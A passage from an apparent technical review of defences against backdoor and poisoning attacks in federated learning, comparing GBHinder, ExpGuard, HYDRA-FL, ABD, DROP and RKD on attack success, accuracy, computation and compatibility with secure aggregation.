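The client finds $\delta$ by randomly adding and removing edges in its graphs, then measuring how far the current model's output on the altered graphs is from the anchor's output on the originals. A large $\delta$ suggests that the model is unstable and possibly poisoned, so $a$ rises and the anchor changes less. With the defaults $a_0=0.9$ and $\gamma=10$, $a$ is about 0.09 at $\delta=0.01$ and 0.57 at $\delta=0.1$.

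These settings give the anchor limited protection. Even at the maximum of $a=0.9$, only 35% of the original anchor remains after the ten passes in a round. The random edge changes also may not resemble the trigger, so a backdoored model could respond normally to them. It would then get a low $\delta$, and the client would replace nearly all of its anchor.

The published algorithm starts the next anchor from the model the client had at the end of its last round of training, not from this mixture. GBHinder's long-term safety therefore depends on that model being clean. If some of the backdoor survives in it, the next anchor contains the backdoor too, and the first penalty pulls the shared model towards poisoned activity.

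### If the history starts poisoned

A new client trains its first anchor on its own data. Attackers therefore can't influence this anchor, but it may be weak if the client has little data. On PROTEINS, a dataset of protein structures, each of the ten clients has only about 89 training graphs.

Zhu and colleagues did not test what happens when honest clients begin with a poisoned anchor, and their closest evidence comes from varying the update rule. When they lowered $a_0$ or $\gamma$ so that the anchor absorbed more of the current model, attack success rose, which they attribute to backdoor knowledge entering the anchor. Removing the adaptive update altogether raised attack success from 9.13% to 41.72% on NCI1 at α = 0.5. It also lowered accuracy by more than ten points, because each client's anchor reflected only its own unusual data.

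The *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix* (2026) for GBHinder gives commands for the main comparison that run 500 rounds before any attack, so nearly every client has a clean history when the attack begins. The attack lasts 100 rounds, and another 400 follow without it. Zhu and colleagues report attack success in the last round, so if the paper's figures come from this schedule, they measure how much of the backdoor is left 400 rounds after the attack ends. GBHinder would face a harder test if attackers were present from the first round.

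### What GBHinder stops

The main tests used ten clients, two of them malicious, with five taking part in each round. The table gives attack success for the two strongest attacks. Opt-GDBA optimises the shape and position of the trigger. NI-GDBA learns changes to a graph that exploit the model's existing weaknesses, without altering the training data.

| Dataset | Opt-GDBA, no defence | Opt-GDBA, GBHinder | NI-GDBA, no defence | NI-GDBA, GBHinder |
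|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 87.11% | 6.51% | 86.94% | 8.64% |
| PROTEINS | 92.83% | 6.12% | 88.11% | 9.75% |
| DD | 78.53% | 4.32% | 84.86% | 8.39% |
| AIDS | 84.62% | 2.35% | 87.33% | 8.78% |

In these tests, accuracy was at most 1.2 points below the undefended model's. Uneven data raised attack success only slightly on NCI1, from 6.44% when the data were almost IID to 9.13% at α = 0.5. Attack success exceeded 10% in some other tests, reaching 18.62% on DD when the attacker designed the trigger to satisfy GBHinder's penalties.

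Zhu and colleagues also raised the malicious client ratio from 10% to 50%. The shared model became less safe at the higher ratios, because the server keeps averaging in malicious updates at full weight. But the honest clients' own models, measured just before averaging, kept a low attack success rate. When many clients are malicious, an honest client should therefore use the model it has cleaned itself rather than the one it downloads.

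### When the current clients are still good enough

*MULTIKD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues), a defence from some of the same researchers, instead uses every current client model as a teacher, without trying to exclude malicious ones. The server starts the student from the average of the client models and trains it on a small set of clean, labelled graphs. The student learns to match the teachers' attention maps and the relations between their layers. Zhang and colleagues reason that even a backdoored teacher can pass on useful knowledge of clean graphs.

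Under MULTIKD, Opt-GDBA's attack success was 0.11% on NCI1 and 0.54% on PROTEINS, both lower than under GBHinder, but it was higher on DD, at 6.84%. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different networks by default, and MULTIKD's server took its clean graphs from the test set. Still, these results suggest that current clients can be adequate teachers if the server has clean data and uses more than their final predictions. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the share of malicious clients, so it is unclear how many MULTIKD can tolerate before an outside model or a client's own history becomes the safer teacher.

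## When the teachers are dishonest: limits on what distillation removes

A server that distils from its own clients must expect some teachers to be dishonest. How far a minority can mislead the student depends on how the server combines the teachers' outputs. In one simple case, averaging the outputs before the softmax instead of after it lets one client overrule nine others. A backdoor can also reach the student through the images used for distillation, or through the way backdoored teachers respond to them. An average that no single client can dominate may not be enough to stop this.

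### Sharing predictions instead of parameters

Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta measured the influence of dishonest teachers in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (ICLR 2025). "Byzantine" is the usual term for clients that may behave in any way. In their setting, called FedDistill, the server sends its model to the clients, which train it on their private data, as in federated averaging. Each client then returns its class probabilities for a public set of unlabelled images, but not its parameters. The server averages the probabilities and trains its own model to reproduce them.

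In federated averaging, a single client can take over the shared model by scaling up its update. A client in FedDistill cannot do this, because its probabilities for an image must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and they affect the shared model only through the labels that model learns from.

The limit on its influence is easy to calculate. Let $a$ be the fraction of dishonest clients, $p_H$ the honest clients' average probabilities for an image and $p_B$ the dishonest clients'. The server's average is $\bar p=(1-a)p_H+a\,p_B$, so

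$$\lVert \bar p-p_H\rVert_1=a\,\lVert p_B-p_H\rVert_1\le 2a .$$

The L1 distance between two sets of class probabilities cannot exceed 2, because each set adds up to 1. If 10% of clients are dishonest, they can shift the average by at most 0.2, which means moving 0.1 of the probability from the right class to a wrong one.

Roux and colleagues prove a similar result using Euclidean distance, where two sets of probabilities are at most $\sqrt2$ apart. The server's gradient then differs from the one it would get from honest clients alone by at most $\sqrt2\,aC$, where $C$ depends on the model and the images. Training therefore ends near a point where the honest clients' loss is almost flat. Since $C$ could be large, this result can't be used to predict how much accuracy a server might lose.

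It is more useful to know when dishonest clients can change the most likely class. Suppose the honest clients' average puts the leading class ahead of the runner-up by a probability of $m$. The dishonest clients do best by putting everything on the runner-up, and they succeed only if

$$m<\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

For the attackers to change an image's label, the lead must be below 0.11 if 10% of clients are dishonest, below 0.25 if 20% are, and below 0.82 if 45% are. At 45%, the attackers can therefore change the label of any image about which the honest clients have some real doubt.

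### What still harms learning

Roux and colleagues tested FedDistill close to that extreme, with nine dishonest clients out of 20. The data were IID, and the attackers could see every honest prediction before sending their own. In the mildest attack, the attackers all gave the same random label to each image. In the second, they put all their probability on the class that the honest clients considered least likely. In the third, they chose the class least similar to the one the honest clients predicted, such as "dog" for a ship.

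The table gives the shared model's final accuracy. Without an attack it was 80.2% on CINIC-10 and 87.7% on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Attackers' label | Plain mean | Geometric median | Cronus | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | Random | 76.9% | 79.3% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| CINIC-10 | Least likely | 54.6% | 75.0% | 71.1% | 77.4% |
| CINIC-10 | Least similar | 45.9% | 71.2% | 65.9% | 79.2% |
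| CIFAR-10 | Random | 84.6% | 85.4% | 84.7% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Least likely | 73.4% | 83.3% | 80.6% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Least similar | 68.4% | 78.4% | 74.5% | 85.5% |

Random labels do little damage, probably because the errors vary from image to image and the student cannot learn a pattern from them. The "least similar" attack gives nearly every ship the same wrong label, which a student can learn as easily as the correct one.

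The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the clients' predictions. Roux and colleagues used it instead of taking the median of each class separately, because the separate medians may not add up to 1. For the predictions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0, 1), the separate medians are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 0.9. FedRAD avoids this problem by taking the median of the logits and then applying softmax.

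ExpGuard is their own defence. Like Cronus, it finds the direction in which the clients' predictions vary most and measures how far out each client lies. Cronus uses this to discard predictions for one image at a time, whereas ExpGuard combines the distances over all the public images into a score $\sigma_i$ for each client. It then lowers the client's weight $p_i$ and carries the new weight into the next round:

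$$p_i\leftarrow p_i\,e^{-\sigma_i}.$$

If each of the 11 honest clients scores 0.2 per round and each of the nine dishonest ones scores 1, the dishonest clients' share of the total weight falls from 45% to 27% after one round and to 1.5% after five. DROP's penalty scores build up over rounds in a similar way, but they depend only on whether clustering flagged a client, while ExpGuard also uses how much of an outlier the client was.

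Attackers can counter this by copying, for each image, whichever honest client's prediction would do the most damage, so that nothing they send looks unusual. On CINIC-10, accuracy under ExpGuard then fell to about 73% for both of the stronger attacks. On CIFAR-100 it fell to 49.3% and 46.4%, compared with 57.2% and 62.1% when the attackers did not hide, and 66.8% without an attack. Against these hidden attacks, the plain mean did slightly better than ExpGuard.

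Multiplying weights can also fail badly. ExpGuard can take its scores from other aggregation rules, and Roux and colleagues write that it makes all of them more resilient. But they report only 2.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the "least similar" attack when ExpGuard uses scores from Cronus, compared with 74.5% for Cronus alone. Random guessing would give 10%, so the student must have learned the attackers' labels, presumably because the honest clients had the higher outlier scores and lost their weight. The 2.3% may be unreliable, because the same table repeats the CINIC-10 results for the plain mean under CIFAR-10.

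All of these attacks are designed to lower accuracy. But a client with a stealthy backdoor returns normal probabilities for clean public images, so ExpGuard would give it a normal score, as FedRAD does.

### Why averaging logits is different

DROP and RKD average logits, which have no upper or lower limit. The bound of $2a$ therefore does not apply to either of them.

Take a task with two classes, where only the margin matters, meaning the logit of the right class minus the logit of the wrong one. Nine honest models have a margin of +4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.982 for the right class. One dishonest model has a margin of −60. The mean margin is

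$$\frac{9\times 4-60}{10}=-2.4,$$

which gives the right class a probability of only 0.08. If the server converts each model's logits to probabilities first, the mean is

$$\frac{9\times 0.982+0}{10}\approx 0.88 .$$

One client has reversed the answer when logits are averaged and lowered its probability by a tenth when probabilities are averaged. Any margin below −36 from that client would reverse the mean logits, but no margin could bring the mean probability below 0.88.

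This attack is a calculation and has not been tested on DROP or RKD. Both methods screen the clients' parameters before distilling, and might reject a model that returns such extreme logits. Alharbi and colleagues also soften RKD's averaged logits with a temperature, but this would not undo the attack, because dividing −2.4 by a positive number leaves it negative.

The danger depends on which images the server uses. RKD teaches with real images, on which an attacker planting a backdoor would want its model to return ordinary logits. An attacker could use extreme logits there to ruin accuracy, but this would be easy to notice. In DROP, the generator is trained to produce images on which the student disagrees with the teachers' average. If a backdoored model returned an enormous logit for its target class whenever the trigger appeared, the generator would be strongly rewarded for producing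 the trigger, and the honest teachers' logits would be too small to offset the enormous one in the average.

Averaging probabilities would help even against attackers who send logits of normal size. In the ten-client example, averaging logits produces "horse" once 38% of the teachers are malicious, but averaging probabilities produces it only at about 50%. Averaging logits can be safer if the honest models are much more confident than the malicious ones, but the attackers control their own models' confidence.

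Switching to probabilities would not give DROP or RKD all the protection of FedDistill, because their clients still send parameters. RKD starts its student from an average of the selected models, so a malicious client that passes the screening influences the student directly. DROP's student probably starts from random weights, but in the rounds between distillations the shared model is an ordinary average. In FedDistill, the server starts a new model in every round and trains it until it stops improving. Roux and colleagues did this for accuracy, because a model trained on poor early labels never fully recovered, but it also prevents weights from carrying over from one round's server model to the next.

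### When honest clients learn from a poisoned server

Some federations use distillation in the opposite direction, with the shared model as the teacher and the clients as students, to help with non-IID data. A client that holds mostly pictures of cats tends to forget other animals during local training, and imitating the shared model helps it retain what it learned about them. FedNTD has clients match the shared model's outputs for all classes except the correct one. MOON has them match the shared model's internal representation of each image.

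Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2024) found in *HYDRA-FL* that distilling from the shared model into clients' local models can make poisoning worse, an effect they call attack amplification. If malicious clients have damaged the shared model, an honest client that imitates it picks up some of the damage and sends it back to the server in its next update.

They tested it with 20% of clients malicious. The attackers knew the honest clients' data and the server's defence, and altered their own parameters directly to reduce accuracy. The server used a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging the rest. The table gives accuracy without an attack, then under attack. The HYDRA-FL column shows their remedy applied to FedNTD.

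| Data | Federated averaging | FedNTD | HYDRA-FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.12% / 74.48% | 93.03% / 58.09% | 92.69% / 76.67% |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.05 | 44.69% / 31.27% | 46.94% / 21.72% | 46.92% / 25.15% |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | 54.67% / 35.67% | 56.95% / 32.61% | 57.12% / 34.25% |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.3 | 66.34% / 42.53% | 68.00% / 46.72% | 68.10% / 47.03% |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.5 | 70.57% / 48.27% | 71.79% / 52.51% | 71.22% / 52.57% |
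| CIFAR-100 | 26.17% / 12.92% | 29.10% / 13.92% | 28.90% / 14.33% |

FedNTD is always more accurate than federated averaging when there is no attack. Under attack, it is 16 points less accurate than federated averaging on MNIST and almost 10 points less accurate on the most uneven version of CIFAR-10. But it is still more accurate at α = 0.3 and α = 0.5, and on CIFAR-100. In separate tests, MOON was less accurate than federated averaging under attack in every setting, by 0.4 to 5.2 points.

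Khan and colleagues argue that amplification affects any method that aligns clients with the server. In their formal argument, they assume the point in dispute, that stronger distillation raises the loss whenever any client is malicious. The results for FedNTD contradict this assumption. Amplification seems to depend on how uneven the data are and how badly the attack has damaged the teacher.

Their remedy moves part of the imitation to an early layer of the client's network. Early layers detect simple features such as edges, which Khan and colleagues expect poisoning to affect less than the final predictions. They attach a small extra classifier to an early layer and train with

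$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}+\frac{\beta}{b}\,D(q,s)+\gamma\,D(e,s).$$

Here $D$ measures how far the client's final output $q$, or the extra classifier's output $e$, is from the shared model's output $s$. The imitation has strength $\beta/b$ at the final layer and $\gamma$ at the early one, so a larger $b$ weakens it at the final layer.

HYDRA-FL was more accurate than FedNTD under attack in all six rows, although by less than half a percentage point in three of them. At α = 0.05, setting $b$ to 4 instead of 1 raised HYDRA-FL's accuracy under attack from 25.15% to 28.81%. That is still below the 31.27% that federated averaging reached, so using no distillation would have been better against this kind of attack on very uneven data.

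Clients in DROP and RKD are not trained to imitate the shared model, so amplification does not affect these defences directly. It could matter if a federation combined one of them with FedNTD or MOON to cope with non-IID data. Honest clients' models would then stay closer to the shared model during local training. If the shared model had a backdoor, they might lose it more slowly and be worse teachers at the next distillation. This is a guess, because Khan and colleagues tested only attacks on accuracy.

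### Generated images and a possible repair

Image generators tend to reproduce the trigger, whereas the argument that distillation removes backdoors assumes that the teaching images don't contain it. Hong and colleagues demonstrated this problem and proposed a defence, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD (ABD), which tries to keep images containing the trigger out of distillation and then repairs the student.

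ABD detects suspicious images by having the server shuffle the channels in the teacher's last few layers. Each channel responds to a different feature. An ordinary picture activates many channels, while a trigger tends to rely on a few very strong ones. Shuffling therefore changes most of the teacher's predictions for ordinary pictures, but the teacher's response to a trigger may stay the same. If an image still gets the same label after the shuffle, ABD treats it as suspect. It steers the generator away from such images, or gives them less weight if the images come from a fixed set.

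Some shuffles fail to separate triggers from ordinary features, so ABD also repairs the student late in training. The server searches for a single small pattern that would change the student's outputs on most images, then trains the student to ignore it. The server doesn't need to know the real trigger, but the repair works only if the trigger is among the strongest such patterns.

The tests used a single backdoored teacher and CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the student's accuracy, followed by attack success.

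| Trigger | Generated images | Generated images with ABD | Clean CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid patch | 71.9% / 96.9% | 68.3% / 0.7% | 74.6% / 4.3% |
| Watermark | 82.7% / 93.9% | 78.2% / 22.5% | 77.5% / 11.1% |
| 3×3 square | 80.9% / 96.8% | 71.7% / 33.3% | 72.9% / 1.7% |
| Blended pattern | 77.0% / 74.4% | 71.5% / 23.1% | 78.0% / 4.3% |
| 8×8 square | 80.5% / 57.2% | 75.2% / 9.3% | 72.6% / 17.8% |

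ABD reduces attack success in every row, but it also lowers accuracy by 3.6 to 9.2 points. With ABD, the grid patch almost never works, but the 3×3 square still works a third of the time. Neither shuffling nor the repair step is enough by itself for every trigger. In a test without the usual check for a good shuffle, the watermark worked 57.0% of the time with shuffling alone, 44.1% with the repair step alone and 22.5% with both.

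Distilling on clean images is not a perfect defence either. The 8×8 square had an attack success rate of 17.8%, while ordinary mistakes would explain only about 3%. This doesn't prove that the backdoor passed through clean data, because a patch that large may push even a clean model towards the target class.

Hong and colleagues also distilled with patches cut from one large photograph. Although the backdoored teacher played no part in choosing these patches, the watermark trigger still worked in the student 100% of the time and the grid trigger 99.6%. They suggest that some patches may have resembled the watermark by chance, since it looks rather like random noise, but this explanation is less convincing for the grid. The result casts doubt on another assumption of the removal argument, that a backdoored teacher responds to images without the trigger just as an honest one would. It may do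 so on ordinary pictures from the task but not on unfamiliar ones. With ABD, the watermark's success rate fell to 21.8%, but accuracy fell by 20 points.

These backdoors do not always transfer from teacher to student. When the teacher was a deeper network, the grid patch worked in the student only 4.6% of the time, even with the same method of generating images. Triggers spread thinly across the whole image also often failed to transfer.

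Unlike these tests, DROP has many teachers and a small set of clean images to guide its generator. Hong and colleagues left teacher ensembles in federated learning to later work. ABD's shuffling test could suit DROP, since the server holds every client's parameters and could shuffle each model separately. If the response to a generated image survived shuffling in only a few models, the server would have evidence against those clients as well as the image. But if the shared model had already passed the backdoor to every client, the response would survive in all the models.

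### Backdoors that survive clean images

Wang and Zhao reported in *BackWeak* (November 2025) that a backdoor with a barely visible trigger can pass reliably to students of various designs, even through ordinary distillation on clean data. This violates the condition that a backdoored teacher's outputs on clean images carry no trace of the backdoor.

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues found that a backdoor tied to patterns already common in clean data kept working more than 94% of the time in student models distilled on clean ImageNet images. The teaching images already contained the trigger patterns naturally, so checking for doctored images would not have removed them. Lee and colleagues conclude that distillation on clean data is not a general way to purify a model.

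A student can acquire a backdoor even from an honest teacher if the distillation data is poisoned, as Ma (2025) showed in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*. The server therefore has to know where its distillation images came from, whether they are a public collection, as in FedDF, or seed data, as in DROP. An honest majority of clients offers little protection, because the attack can work even when every teacher is honest.

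The honest majority may be more useful against the other two kinds of backdoor. Wang and Zhao, and Lee and colleagues, both assume that the attacker trains the only teacher, but in a federation a malicious client controls one teacher among many. If a fifth of the teachers give slightly distorted probabilities for clean images, averaging reduces the distortion to a fifth of its size. If a clean image contains the trigger, the honest teachers will still label it correctly, so a student that follows the average should learn the right answer if the honest teachers are confident.

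This protection works only while the honest teachers are free of the backdoor. If they have acquired it from the shared model, as may have happened with DROP on non-IID photographs, their outputs may contain the same trace of it as the attackers' outputs, and averaging would preserve that trace.

### RKD against an anti-distillation backdoor

The best counter-evidence is RKD's test against ADBA, the attack designed to survive distillation. Alharbi and colleagues adapted ADBA, which originally targeted a single teacher, to a federation. RKD kept attack success below 17%, as in its other tests. A backdoor built to survive distillation can therefore fail against a complete defence, even on uneven data.

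The test is less informative about distillation itself, because RKD's screening blocked two other attacks even without the distillation step. If the screening also excluded the ADBA clients, their backdoored models never became teachers, so the models' ability to survive distillation did not affect the result.

The adaptation may also have weakened the attack. Alharbi and colleagues treat the shared model as the teacher and the clients' models as students, whereas RKD reverses these roles. A trigger optimised to pass from the server to the clients may not pass well in the other direction.

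In a harder test, malicious clients would poison about 1% of their data, so that most of them pass the screening, and would optimise their backdoor to survive the transfer from client to server. Measuring attack success in both the averaged model and the distilled student would separate what distillation removes from what the screening had already kept out.

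## What the defences cost in accuracy, computation, data and privacy

No one can know in advance whether a client will attack, so the server has to run its defence all the time, and the drawbacks also affect federations in which every client is honest. DROP mainly reduces accuracy and takes up server time. RKD loses less accuracy but needs much more data on the server. Both examine each client's model separately, so neither works with ordinary secure aggregation.

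### Accuracy when nobody attacks

Syros and colleagues measured accuracy on IID data with no malicious clients.

| Dataset | No defence | DROPlet | FLIP | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.56% | 87.33% | 81.25% | 76.07% |
| CINIC-10 | 74.71% | 74.62% | 67.73% | 65.4% |
| EMNIST | 89.01% | 89.15% | 88.31% | 89.32% |

DROP nearly doubles the error rate on CIFAR-10, from 12.4% to 23.9%, but does not reduce accuracy on EMNIST. DROPlet, which omits distillation, never lowers accuracy by more than a quarter of a percentage point, so distillation causes nearly all of DROP's loss. FLIP probably loses more accuracy than the table suggests, because its figures exclude clean images that it leaves unclassified.

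Syros and colleagues explain that model stealing never copies a model exactly. Their results under attack suggest that the ordinary rounds between distillations recover some of the lost accuracy. In the ten CIFAR-10 settings where the attack succeeds against an undefended model, DROP lowers mean accuracy from 86.3% to 72.7%, with losses ranging from 7.5 to 20.4 percentage points. Each client has about 1,000 images, so the batch size and the number of local passes determine how many gradient steps the client takes per round.

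| Gradient steps per client per round | Settings | Mean accuracy, no defence | Mean accuracy, DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 84.9% | 66.9% |
| 16 | 3 | 85.4% | 69.8% |
| 20 to 40 | 4 | 88.1% | 79.3% |

The accuracy loss is about 18 points when clients take 8 steps and 9 points when they take at least 20. Learning rates also differ between the settings, so the number of steps may not fully explain the difference. A server could probably gain some accuracy by ending training just before a distillation is due rather than just after one. On IID data this would add little risk, since attack success stayed low between distillations.

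DROP has the worst trade-off between accuracy and protection on non-IID images. With CIFAR-10 split at α = 1, 10 or 100, it lowered accuracy by 14 to 17 points, and the backdoor mostly remained.

Older defences can also reduce accuracy on non-IID data. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch under several defences, with no attackers present, in *BackFed*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences. Accuracy was 74.8% with plain averaging, 54.1% with the coordinate-wise median and 10.2% with FoolsGold. In the IID tests by Syros and colleagues, the median reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by half a point and FoolsGold reduced it by four points.

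### Would a better distillation method help?

Syros and colleagues point out that three of their ten settings reach about 80% accuracy under DROP, but they don't want a defence that works only in chosen settings. They reply mainly that a better distillation method could replace MAZE, the model-stealing technique that DROP adapts.

*ZOPGA-KD* (Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues, 2026) is a recent candidate that needs no generator. It starts from smooth colour gradients and adjusts the pixels until the teacher assigns 99.9% probability to a chosen class. The student then trains on a fixed collection of these images. The table compares it with MAZE and DROP on CIFAR-10, counting the queries used to make the images and to train on them. For DROP, the "teacher" is the undefended federated model and the query budget covers one distillation.

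| Method | Teacher | Student | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 87.56% | 76.07% | 5 million |
| MAZE | 92.26% | 89.85% | 30 million |
| ZOPGA-KD, 40,000 images | 95.31% | 87.97% | 44 million |
| ZOPGA-KD, 200,000 images | 95.13% | 91.32% | About 201 million |

ZOPGA-KD produces far more accurate students than DROP, which uses MAZE. But with a larger budget, MAZE also produced a far more accurate student than DROP's. It lost less accuracy than ZOPGA-KD and used fewer queries, although the two used different networks. DROP's loss of accuracy may therefore be due more to its small budget than to its use of MAZE.

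ZOPGA-KD uses nine queries for each adjustment of an image, mostly to estimate a gradient that a federated server could calculate directly because it holds the teachers' parameters. Mukherjee and colleagues also list a 2021 method that uses the teacher's parameters. It reached 93.31% accuracy with the same two network designs and no real images, so a student can learn from artificial data without losing more than ten points.

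However, these tests all used a single honest teacher. Adjusting an image until a model confidently classifies it as a horse is much like searching for an unknown trigger, and in a backdoored model, adding the attacker's patch may be the easiest way to get that classification. A method that copies the teacher more faithfully might copy the backdoor as well. The newer results support Syros and colleagues on accuracy, but anyone who replaced MAZE would have to repeat the security tests.

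### Running times

In Syros and colleagues' tests on non-IID data, a complete training run took about 30 minutes with DROPlet, similar to the time with most older defences. It took 2 hours with DROP and up to 57 hours with FLIP. They call DROP's increase minimal, but it quadruples the running time. FLIP's extra work runs on the clients. A real federation would spread that work over many devices, but it would strain phones more than DROP's extra work strains a server.

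Alharbi and colleagues instead report "defence times" in seconds. Yang and colleagues give the extra time for FilterFL and several older methods in the 2023 version of their paper. Two defences, FLAME and RLR, appear in both sets of timings. RLR reverses a parameter's update when too few clients agree on its direction.

| Defence | Alharbi and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RLR | 0.020 s | 0.063 s |
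| FLAME | 37.064 s | 1.132 s |
| FilterFL | – | 3.852 s |
| RKD | 42.029 s | – |
| FedDF | 141.714 s | – |
| FedBE | 198.765 s | – |

FLAME took 33 times as long in one paper as in the other, so times from different papers are a poor guide to which method is faster. The times for RKD and DROP are even harder to compare, because Syros and colleagues timed whole runs, including the clients' training, while Alharbi and colleagues timed only the defence. Alharbi and colleagues also don't state the dataset, the hardware, or whether the time is for one round or a whole run.

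In Alharbi and colleagues' own comparison, RKD is more than three times as fast as FedDF. They credit this to reducing each model to a single similarity score before clustering, but that can't explain the saving, because FedDF and FedBE don't cluster models. It may come from using fewer teachers or a shorter distillation.

FilterFL stops more attacks when its generators train longer in each round, but the defence then takes more time. Yang and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-100 at α = 0.1. With two training steps, the defence took 0.872 seconds and the attack succeeded 87.60% of the time. Five steps took 2.126 seconds and reduced attack success to 3.88%, and ten took 3.852 seconds and reduced it to 0.60%. Training beyond ten steps brought no further benefit. For comparison, one client's ordinary training took 1.335 seconds on the same machine.

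### Counting the work instead

Counting operations avoids the differences in hardware and code. Suppose a round has $n$ client models with $d$ parameters each. Measuring the distance between two models takes a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition for every parameter, and there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. In distillation, $K$ teachers each process $M$ images, and one forward pass (running one image through one network) takes $F$ operations. The two kinds of work are roughly

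$$W_{\text{clustering}}\approx\tfrac{3}{2}\,n^2 d,\qquad W_{\text{distillation}}\approx K\,M\,F .$$

If the number of clients doubles, clustering takes four times as much work. Distillation takes twice as much, provided the number of images stays the same. Clustering grows faster, but it starts from almost nothing. DROP uses ResNet-18, which has about 11.2 million parameters. For 25 models there are 300 pairs, so all the distances take

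$$300\times 3\times 11.2\text{ million}\approx 10\text{ billion operations.}$$

A network reuses most of its parameters at many positions in the image, so a forward pass takes far more operations than the network has parameters. In the version of ResNet-18 usually used for small images, one pass takes about 0.56 billion multiplications and as many additions. Comparing all 25 models therefore takes about as much computation as nine forward passes.

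The next table shows other parts of the defences on the same scale, using the CIFAR-10 settings. Training on an image takes about as long as three forward passes, because computing the gradients takes roughly twice as long as the forward pass itself.

| Work | How it adds up | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| DROP's distances between models | 300 pairs | About 9 |
| One round of local training in the DROP tests | 25 clients × 1,000 images × 2 passes × 3 | 150,000 |
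| Teachers' outputs in RKD | Up to 30 teachers × 8,000 images | Up to 240,000 |
| Uncertainty scores in SD-CSFL | 30 clients × 14,523 images | 436,000 |
| One distillation in DROP | Query budget | At least 5 million |

DROP distils every five rounds on CIFAR-10, so each distillation takes at least 6.7 times as much work as the local training in those rounds. This is broadly consistent with a run that takes four times as long, if Syros and colleagues timed a CIFAR-10 run. The fourfold running time also suggests that their budget of 5 million counts an image once for each teacher that processes it. If 20 teachers each processed all 5 million images, distillation would need 100 million forward passes, over a hundred times the work of local training. If the 20 teachers share the budget, the student learns from at most 250,000 generated images each time, which may be another reason for its low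 accuracy.

Reducing models to single scores, as RKD does, saves very little computation. For 30 ResNet-18 models, calculating full distances takes about as much computation as 13 forward passes, while producing the teachers' outputs in the same round can take 240,000 passes. Clustering would need about 18,000 clients in a single round to take as much computation as 5 million forward passes. A better reason for using scores is the hope that they make the clusters more reliable. The amount of computation also doesn't account for the 37 seconds FLAME took, so much of that time is probably due to how the code was written.

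### What the server has to hold

DROP's seed data must come from the same distribution as the clients' data and is limited to about the size of one client's dataset, which on CIFAR-10 is 2% of the training data. RKD sets aside 16% of the training data for the server. On CIFAR-10 that is 8,000 images, leaving 1,400 for each of the 30 clients, so the server holds nearly six times as much as any client. Neither method needs labels, but both need images that are free of triggers.

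This difference helps explain why distillation raises accuracy in RKD but lowers it in DROP. A server with RKD's 8,000 images could use them instead of a generator to distil DROP's student, but nobody has tested that combination against the stealthy attacks studied in DROP.

RKD may not need so much data, because FedDF worked reasonably well with about half as many images as a single client held. FilterFL needs no auxiliary data.

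Whether keeping clean data on the server compromises privacy depends on the task. Dao and colleagues argue that it contradicts the privacy guarantees of federated learning, but a company training a model to recognise planes and ships can collect its own photographs without using data from anyone's phone. The objection is stronger for hospital scans, because any realistic set of clean scans has to come from patients. If a hospital volunteers the data, the server must also trust that hospital not to be the attacker.

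### The conflict with secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates. In a common design, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the random numbers cancel in the sum.

| Client | Update | Shared with A | Shared with B | Shared with C | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
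| A | 5 | – | +70 | −20 | 55 |
| B | 3 | −70 | – | +40 | −27 |
| C | 4 | +20 | −40 | – | −16 |

The server receives 55, −27 and −16. Each number is meaningless alone, but they add up to 12, the sum of the real updates, which is all the server needs for federated averaging.

DROP, however, cannot compare masked models or run images through each one. RKD, SD-CSFL, FedREDefense and most older defences have the same problem, so distillation did not create it. But distillation makes the loss of privacy more serious, because the server runs a model-stealing technique on models trained on private data. The more closely the artificial images resemble real ones, the more they could reveal about that data.

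One possible compromise is local differential privacy, in which each client adds random noise to its update before sending it. The server can still read the individual updates but learns less from them. One person's data can change the probability of any given message by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so a smaller value of the parameter ε means more privacy. Yang and colleagues tested FilterFL with such noise on MNIST at α = 0.5.

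| ε | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, FilterFL | Attack success, FilterFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 98.46% | 98.55% | 0.31% |
| 30 | 91.43% | 91.23% | 0.33% |
| 10 | 87.02% | 85.56% | 0.42% |
| 5 | 57.66% | 51.23% | 0.98% |

The malicious clients in these tests added no noise, and FilterFL still stopped them. But privacy noise greatly reduced accuracy with or without the defence. Accuracy on an easy dataset fell by more than ten points even at ε = 10, a very weak guarantee that lets the protected data change the probability of an output by a factor of about 22,000.

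Defences that rely on a trusted server conflict with privacy-preserving technology, so Zhu and colleagues designed GBHinder to run on the clients instead. But every client has to store a second model and do extra computation during training, and the shared model remains less safe than the clients' cleaned copies.

Parts of the other defences could also run on the average alone. FilterFL's generators compare the old shared model with the new average, neither of which reveals a single client's update. A server using secure aggregation could still look for a trigger and discard the whole round if it found one, but it couldn't tell which clients were responsible. CLIP-Fed's training with CLIP also needs only the average, but Gai and colleagues did not test it without the clustering that comes first.

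In a variation on FedDistill, clients could instead send masked predictions. The server would learn the sum of their probabilities and could train a student on the mean. However, the server could not check that the masked numbers are probabilities, so a client could send −60 and outweigh the others. The protocol would need a cryptographic proof that each hidden value is between 0 and 1.

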